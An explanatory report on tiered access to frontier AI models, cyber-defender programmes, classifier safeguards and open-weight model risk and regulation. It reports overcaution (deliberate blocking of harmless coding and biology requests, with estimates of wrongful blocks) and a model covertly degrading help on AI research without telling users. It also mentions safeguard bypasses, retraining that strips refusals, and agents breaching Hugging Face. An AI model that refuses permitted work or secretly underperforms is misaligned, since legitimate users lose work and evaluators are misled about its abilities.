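
Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 gave economists an early chance to measure how losing access affected programmers. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries before and after the block. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change in Italy is the effect of the block.

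*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around the block also rose significantly, judging by Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

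The same economists replaced the paper behind the 50% figure a year later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 users and measured the quality of code as well as its quantity. For a short time, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Because the effect of the block differed in direction as well as size, the early figure is a poor guide to how it affected the average programmer.

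*Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity in Italy when it examined a limited period around the block. It also explains why such estimates can be too low. Some people in Italy kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, but the data counts them as having lost it. If a share s of the group kept access and was otherwise unaffected, then:

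measured effect = (1 − s) × effect on those who lost access

If a quarter of the group used a VPN, for example, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% for the rest. Including people who had never used ChatGPT makes the measured fall smaller in the same way.

The 2026 shutdown avoided much of this problem because Anthropic turned Fable 5 off everywhere, so users could not regain access with a VPN. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study counted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and measured the share merged within seven days. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test.

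The switch made little visible difference. The share of pull requests merged was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the shutdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the shutdown, compared with 4.8 before the model's release. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. For this group, the benefit of Fable 5 over existing models was probably small, so the shutdown appears to have done less harm than one would expect from the benchmark scores.

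Merged code is a rough measure, however. Developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so that rate could not rise much. In a sample of accepted changes, 95% had been merged by the person who wrote them, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. Developers also had Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, which left little time to reorganise their work around it. A company like Legion, or a security team working on unusually hard problems, could have lost far more than these averages show.

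When Fable 5 came back, many of its early users did not return to it. It had featured in 82% of the group's pull requests during its first three days on sale, but featured in 27% in the first two weeks of July. Some of the early use was probably curiosity about a new model. By July it was also flagging more harmless coding requests, and in the second of those weeks subscribers had to spend credits to use it.

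## Different levels of access for different users

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, sold with stricter safeguards to the public than to vetted organisations. OpenAI divides its users in a similar way. The companies designed these access levels themselves, but US officials now help decide who gets some of the least restricted versions.

### How one model becomes two products

A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen each request with classifiers, and check who the user is. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reports that with this fallback turned off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of offensive hacking. The testers did not try to evade the classifiers.

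Anthropic can lift safeguards one subject at a time. Security organisations got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while the company planned to give selected biologists a version that would help with their research but not with hacking.

The limit on biology was the least precise. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but when it launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test on viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier often can't distinguish the two purposes from a single question.

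Price also determined who could use Fable 5. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. At launch, it was available to API customers and paying subscribers but not on any free plan. Subscribers were to have the model at no extra cost for two weeks and then pay by use. Anthropic attributed this arrangement to limited computing capacity rather than safety.

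### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A request for a chain of software exploits is clearly dangerous, while a request to find flaws in a program is ambiguous because attackers and defenders both do it. Many ordinary coding requests look a little like one of these two kinds, and Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block more of those ordinary requests than it had for any earlier model.

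A wide margin makes the classifiers less likely to let a dangerous request through. It also makes some bypasses less serious, because a trick that only slightly defeats the classifiers may let through only harmless requests. Anthropic says the bypass that led to the June shutdown was of this kind.

The rarer malicious sessions are, the more harmless ones a classifier blocks for each malicious one it stops. Suppose users open a million sessions and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious sessions stops 99. If it also blocks 4% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, it wrongly blocks 39,996, or about 404 for each malicious session it stops.

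| Malicious sessions per million | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions blocked | Wrongful blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 4% | 404 |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 111 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 4% | 4 |

Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious. Loosening the classifier so that it catches 90% of malicious sessions instead of 99%, and interrupts 1% of harmless ones instead of 4%, would spare 29,997 harmless sessions and miss nine more malicious ones. The change would do more harm than good if the average missed attacker does more harm than 3,333 interrupted sessions. That is plausible for someone attacking a power grid, but much less plausible for someone trying to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi.

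Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the example, the classifier affects about 4% of sessions and nearly all of those are harmless, so Anthropic's figure could also include a very high share of mistakes. Anthropic did not say how many of the affected sessions were malicious. The average also hides large differences between users. A novelist might never be switched to Opus 4.8, while a biologist could be switched in most sessions. Users who are switched still get an answer, so they lose less than they would if the request were refused.

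The figure also predates the stricter classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return in July. Companies may find it easier to widen a margin than to narrow it, because a bypass can get a model withdrawn, while a programmer whose harmless request fails will probably rephrase it or use another product.

### Hidden limits on AI research

At launch, Anthropic also deliberately made Fable 5 worse at helping users build highly capable AI, for example at designing a system to train a model across many machines. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Fable 5 did not tell users when this happened, but Anthropic disclosed the practice in the model's system card, a long technical document.

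*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called degrading research help without telling the user "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed this practice. Fable 5 now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and it notifies the user in both cases.

The notice matters because a researcher who gets a poor answer from a secretly weakened model may abandon a good idea, and an outside evaluator may underestimate what the model can do. But The Batch objects to the limit itself, because it restricts customers who want to build a competing product. Blocking help with cyberattacks mostly protects other people, whereas this rule also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each aim influenced the decision.

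### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use its strongest model before the public could. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the companies with early access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In early June, the project grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

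On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had loosened the limits on weaker models for vetted security teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers of the combined programme:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Security teams, smaller security firms, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws |
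| Red Team Access | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only |
| Specialized Access | Also tests on high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | A small group of organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government |

Anthropic compared the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each per tier. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test involved multistage attacks, so Anthropic intended some of the blocks under Defense Access. But defenders who need to test whether an attack would work can use little of the model's ability without Red Team Access.

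### OpenAI's Daybreak and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, has had two tiers since August, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trains specially for security research, including writing exploits.

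Removing filters made little difference for the most sensitive work. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, because its training still made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Vetted users may therefore need a different model for this kind of task, since approval for Daybreak Blue can give them little extra access.

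OpenAI used its Daybreak programme to stagger the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a "Critical" cyber rating. Some organisations in the programme received it on 3 September 2026, and Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and API customers were due to follow within days. Free users and people on the cheapest paid plan would not get it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that many subscribers were annoyed at having to wait and that Sam Altman apologised within hours for a "messy rollout".

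Safety is a better explanation for giving defenders a head start than for excluding free users, since a criminal can afford a subscription. Free users were more likely left out because of cost, though safety measures may have added to that cost. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

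Even for paying users, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but not with creating exploits. OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue later. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work with no obvious link to security, especially long tasks. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops, so a business that runs Astra overnight could lose hours of work to one false alarm.

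### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The case for giving defenders early access is that they can repair their software before attackers get an equally strong model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

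Repairs have been much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives an October total of more than 9,300 patches for roughly 135,000 flaws, or about 7%. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so the true numbers of flaws and patches may be far higher.

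*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found an even lower rate of fixes in Anthropic's public records of open-source flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 of the company's 26,153 findings as fixed, or 0.8%. Its dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. He also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

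Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, and the 0.8% is a harsh measure because people had not yet checked most of the findings. But his comparison of severity is a good reason to discount the headline totals. The security expert Bruce Schneier also complains, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing a flaw before people have installed the fix would help attackers.

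If repair is the bottleneck, early access does the most good for organisations that can fix the code they scan. Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model already on general sale, largely because they were fixing their own code. Better models may also speed up repairs elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites reports that OpenAI's newest security model found 81 new flaws in Firefox and prepared patches for 948 potential issues in the core of the Linux operating system. The Linux work cost $1.2 million. According to one of those reports, the software's owners have patched all the flaws. That is a far better record than Glasswing's in May, and it suggests that a developer can shorten everyone else's wait by using its own computing power for repairs.

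### Who is left waiting

A small security firm can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and expect an answer within days. Red Team Access can take weeks, and in that time a competitor already in the programme can offer clients a better test. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now matters alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a letter to the small company Fintable, approved it for basic break-in testing, but on only one account. Teams that use several accounts must apply for each.

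Anthropic included healthcare when it expanded Glasswing in June, but a hospital with no security specialists would gain little from joining. OpenAI's partner programme may suit such a hospital better, because vetted security companies can use the restricted models on their customers' behalf, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. The hospital would then have to pay the security company. Its research staff may also run into the biology safeguards, which a cybersecurity approval does not lift.

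Independent researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, and they need a record of reported flaws even for Defense Access. Newcomers now have to build that record with weaker tools than established researchers use. OpenAI accepts approved individuals for both Daybreak tiers, but some researchers complain, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

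Access abroad has been patchy. In June, BT became the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few unnamed Indian organisations joined the same month. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access, so a Kenyan electricity company that wanted to test its own grid at that level would need to satisfy US officials as well as Anthropic.

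### Identity checks and stored conversations

To give users different levels of access, a provider has to know more about them. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for identity checks, which can require a government document and a selfie. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* explains that Anthropic may store a template of the user's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Unlike a password, a face can't be replaced if its data is stolen. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about vendors accumulating sensitive identity data. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. This makes a stolen account less useful without collecting biometric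 data.

Anthropic also began keeping all conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those of business customers. It says it will not train models on this data, will log every time a person views it and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records help the company detect attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. But a security team's conversations may describe unfixed flaws, so the stored data would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic has since exempted some approved organisations and plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control.

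### Who chooses the trusted users

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners before it had a systematic way for others to apply. The October tiers are a clear improvement because security teams can now read which work each tier covers and who is eligible. Applicants still can't learn from the published eligibility rules how Anthropic weighs borderline cases or what US officials look for in the top tier. Existing Glasswing members also moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used, which gave those invited early a lasting advantage.

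Users have little recourse outside the company. Someone who thinks Anthropic has wrongly banned their account can appeal, but Anthropic's safeguards team investigates the appeal. OpenAI's safety overview does not explain what makes an account "higher risk", so people in that group may not know why Astra refuses them more often. The government's criteria for approving the first GPT-5.6 customers in June were no clearer.

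The company has good reasons to keep some of this private, because a criminal could use a detailed scoring guide to write a convincing application. But without publishing the guide, it could still give refused applicants a reason and let an independent reviewer check a sample of decisions. The company has a commercial interest in whom it admits, and an outside check would make favouritism easier to detect.

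### A general rule for tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, would take these decisions away from the companies. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign every AI system to one of three tiers:

- AI for Learning has deliberately limited ability. Anyone could use it anonymously or download its weights.
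- AI for Exploration serves research and business. Users would register, and checks would become stricter as the system's capability rose.
- Frontier AI covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, for approved purposes and with full records, and nobody could publish the weights.

The body would score a system on capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. Each score points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

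T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage)

A school tutoring app built on a frontier model might score 1 for its use and 3 for its capability, which would put it in tier 3. The rule stops a company from getting lighter treatment by describing a powerful system as educational. It also errs heavily towards restriction, since one high score outweighs three low ones.

Toh and Jain's rule is hard to apply to Fable 5. The model is at the frontier and can work alone for long periods, so a strict reading would put it in tier 3 and take it away from its ordinary customers. One could argue that Fable 5 with its classifiers is less dangerous than Mythos 5 and belongs in a lower tier. The proposal counts both models and the agents built on them as systems, but it doesn't specify whether an assessor should score a model with its safeguards on or off. Most people's access to the best models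 would depend on that choice. Scoring with safeguards on would keep Fable 5 widely available, but the regulator would then have to retest whenever someone found a serious bypass.

Toh and Jain accept that their plan would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that model weights will leak or developers elsewhere will publish them. They expect access for vetted researchers and a broad middle tier to limit that concentration. A researcher without an institution would still be worse off under the plan than under Daybreak, where individuals can qualify for the most capable security models.

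## Rules for models that anyone can download

Levels of access work only while the provider controls who can use the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, a hospital, a student and a criminal can all download the same model, and neither the company nor a government can take it back.

### What changes when the weights are public

When Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, every customer got it at once. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but the old one keeps working, and people who have built products on it may never switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in one popular model can therefore persist in many products built on it.

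Users can also leave out any filters that run alongside the model and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in August 2026. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, so most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to do this themselves. But the largest models need expensive servers, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

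Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection, because a little retraining can't restore knowledge the model never had. In studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained this way resisted tampering far better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still put the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. The method probably works better for biology than for hacking, since a model that can write and repair software already has much of what an attacker needs.

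### What people get in return

One attraction of open weights is privacy. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* cites a January 2026 order in which a federal judge required OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI had those conversations on its servers, whereas a law firm that runs a model on its own machines keeps the records itself. New laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of about 120 billion parameters, so the firm no longer needs a server room to do this.

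Open weights also make it easier to adapt a model to neglected languages and professions. Researchers who study how a model produces its answers often need the weights, because an API gives them only the output.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hosted models blocked the company's forensic work because of safeguards meant to stop attackers, so it analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2.

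Users can also keep running a downloaded model if a company or government elsewhere decides to cut off access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that it would be damaging if the United States could "turn off the switch" on its AI overnight.

### Marginal risk

Nearly every open model offers some of these benefits, but the danger of a release depends heavily on what attackers can already do. To estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond existing models and tools, an assessor has to name a particular threat, find out which tools already serve it, measure how much ability the new model adds, and judge how much of the harm defences would stop. For a single threat, a rough formula is:

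marginal risk = (N₁ − N₀) × h × (1 − d)

N₀ is the number of attackers who can already carry out the attack, and N₁ is the number who could do so after the release. h is the average harm each attacker would attempt, and d is the share of that harm that defences prevent.

Suppose 40 criminal groups can already attack a certain browser, and a new open model would raise that number to 200. If each group would attempt $5 million of damage and updates would prevent 75% of it, the model's marginal risk is 160 × $5 million × 0.25, or $200 million. If a similar model already let 180 groups make the attack, the same release would add only 20 groups and $25 million of damage. These numbers are invented, but they show how small risks can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Eight releases that each add 20 groups do as much harm as one that adds 160, though each may look acceptable by itself.

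Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The browser's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users.

The threat here is an attack on Firefox users who have not yet received the update. Specialists could already write such attacks by hand, and the public versions of the strongest hosted models refuse to write them. GLM-5.3 lets people without the skill produce them at a low price, so the marginal risk depends on how many of those people would use it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce the danger by getting the update to users sooner, which would raise d without restricting anybody's model.

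The assessor should also test the model an attacker could make from the weights, since the version the developer releases may be much less dangerous. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and it added little to what other open models could do. The comparison with open models is more useful for judging marginal risk, because o3 had safeguards that users couldn't remove.

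### How far open models lag behind

The lag between open and closed models is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open one that performs about as well. Epoch AI published the latest estimate for hacking on 16 October 2026. It put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 months on narrow tasks and 7 months on extended attacks on simulated networks. The American testers at CAISI found GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar at hacking to one from February 2026.

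| Measured by | Published | Ability | Open models tested | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

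The differences between these figures are too small, and the tests too different, to establish a trend. Estimates for GLM-5.3 also differ. The House committee cites an American developer's report that the model builds complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which in April Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If so, the lag for this skill is less than five months. Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview. Both could be right, since a model can be better at one kind of hacking than its score on a broad index suggests.

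The lag between closed and open models largely determines how much time defenders gain from restricting a closed model. Defenders in Project Glasswing had access to Mythos from April, but most of the flaws they had found were still unpatched when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

A short lag also makes the next open release more dangerous, because less of the repair work will be done by then. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027, though AISI's caution about large jumps also applies here. People without servers wait longer. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

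### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models. If a developer publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for officials and for companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

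To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or set special terms for users above a certain size. The House committee found that new licences for some Chinese models make certain large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, so those models may lose the exemption.

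The exemption ends when a model counts as a "systemic risk", usually because its training computation passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An open model then needs the same risk assessment and incident reporting as a closed one. But three leading open models from the winter of 2025–26, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, used only about half that much computation, according to Epoch AI's estimates of 4.2 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An open model can therefore be near the frontier and still have the lighter duties, unless the Commission designates it a systemic risk because of its abilities. The largest Chinese training runs have since reached about twice the threshold, so this gap may matter less for the next generation of models.

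Monitoring is hard to require even above the threshold, because the developer can't see how people use a model they have downloaded. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice therefore puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model.

### Staged release and the November framework

A developer can also publish a model in steps. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access to a hosted version, and Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary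 limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

A two-week delay is long enough to find serious faults in a model's refusals, but much too short for owners to fix vulnerable software. Better refusals also do little to stop people who are willing to retrain the model. So the delay probably reduced accidental and casual misuse more than determined attacks.

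In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It asks a developer to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what a skilled attacker could get out of it by retraining. The developer then compares that exposure with society's ability to withstand the harm, and places the model in one of three zones:

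- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even for modified versions, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosted access while the assessment continues.
- **Red:** the model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't add protection after release. They reserve the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and propose only simple checks for models well below that level.

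This is a reasonable way to organise the decision, but it leaves the hardest part, weighing exposure against society's resilience, to the developer's judgement. Z.ai has a commercial interest in the answer, and the framework presents Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Yet Tse and colleagues explain that current safety training often fails after a few steps of retraining. By that reasoning, GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone only if its hacking ability was acceptable without any safeguards, which is hard to believe if it really matches Mythos Preview at building exploits.

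Voluntary frameworks also fail when developers disagree. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose a common standard under which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. MAIAM's top tier would rule out publication altogether.

### Liability, hardware controls and bans

Some rules apply to the companies that distribute or adapt a model after its release. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that the directive makes companies liable for modified models they deploy. A business that sells a medical chatbot built on a retrained open model would then have a good reason to check that the retraining hadn't damaged the model's safeguards.

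The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a model stripped of its safeguards is unlikely to pay damages. Product liability won't deter criminals either, so it is better suited to preventing accidents than attacks. It is also unsettled how much responsibility the original developer bears when someone else modifies a model to do harm.

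Gomes would put more of the control in the chips. In a technique called attestation, a chip produces a signed record of what it is running, which an inspector can check without trusting the chip's owner. Chips could also limit how much computation they perform for anyone who doesn't provide such a record. People could then download weights freely, but large-scale retraining or use would leave evidence.

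This could work for models that need a data centre, if the main chipmakers took part, but it would not affect the chips people already own. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated such controls for a frontier model. A model that fits on a laptop would be even harder to control this way, because a government would need to monitor personal computers, and Gomes recognises the danger to civil liberties.

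An outright ban is simpler to write. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed barring Chinese AI from the US, and officials considered similar measures in 2026. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

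Mandatory testing would cover open models, which the White House review leaves out. But it could burden small open-weight developers most, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones. Requiring tests only for models that might exceed existing open ones in a dangerous ability would exempt most developers.

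### Whether closing models displaces the danger

Gomes argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe. Most countries can't train a frontier model. By one count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer graphics chips for AI. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. For most other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to run advanced AI under their own control. If governments cut off open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers abroad, where nobody checks what they do.

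He offers two main pieces of evidence. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations prohibited.

Both examples involve products that people could get elsewhere. The smugglers moved chips that Nvidia had already sold, and the employees used chatbots that were open to the public. If a developer never publishes the weights of its best model, and nobody steals them, an attacker has to use something weaker, so the restriction succeeds even if the attacker moves to an unsupervised provider.

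Gomes also points out that people can remove safeguards from hosted models if the provider lets customers retrain them, so keeping the weights private doesn't remove this problem. But a provider can examine the training data, test the altered model and close the account, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy.

His argument is much better against restricting models that already have an open equivalent. A government that blocked GLM-5.2 after the release of GLM-5.3 would inconvenience honest users and hardly affect attackers. His argument is also strong when keeping models closed leaves a country dependent on a foreign company. A Kenyan hospital can use a hosted model, but the June shutdown showed how quickly it could lose access.

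People who accept that open models help both attackers and defenders disagree about who benefits more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Attackers are using these models. The House committee cites reports that someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days in the autumn of 2026, using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The marginal risk in that case depends on whether the attacker could have done it with other tools.

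The case for withholding a model's weights is strongest when the model clearly exceeds every open model in a dangerous ability. The case weakens as open models catch up, and any developer in any country can release one that does.

### American reliance on Chinese models

The United States is a good test of what one country's rules can do, because many American companies now depend on model weights published in China. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported on 20 November 2026 that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the most advanced models, and because no American open model matches them on both price and performance.

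Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, and that Airbnb uses Alibaba's in customer support. Airbnb's use may be small. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Airbnb described its AI as overwhelmingly American in origin and ran its few Chinese models through US providers.

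Nobody knows the total use of open-weight models in the US. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from the US went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate use because it misses companies that run a model on their own machines. It could also overstate the Chinese share because it misses the many large customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also gives a cheap model used for bulk work more weight than an expensive one used for a few hard problems.

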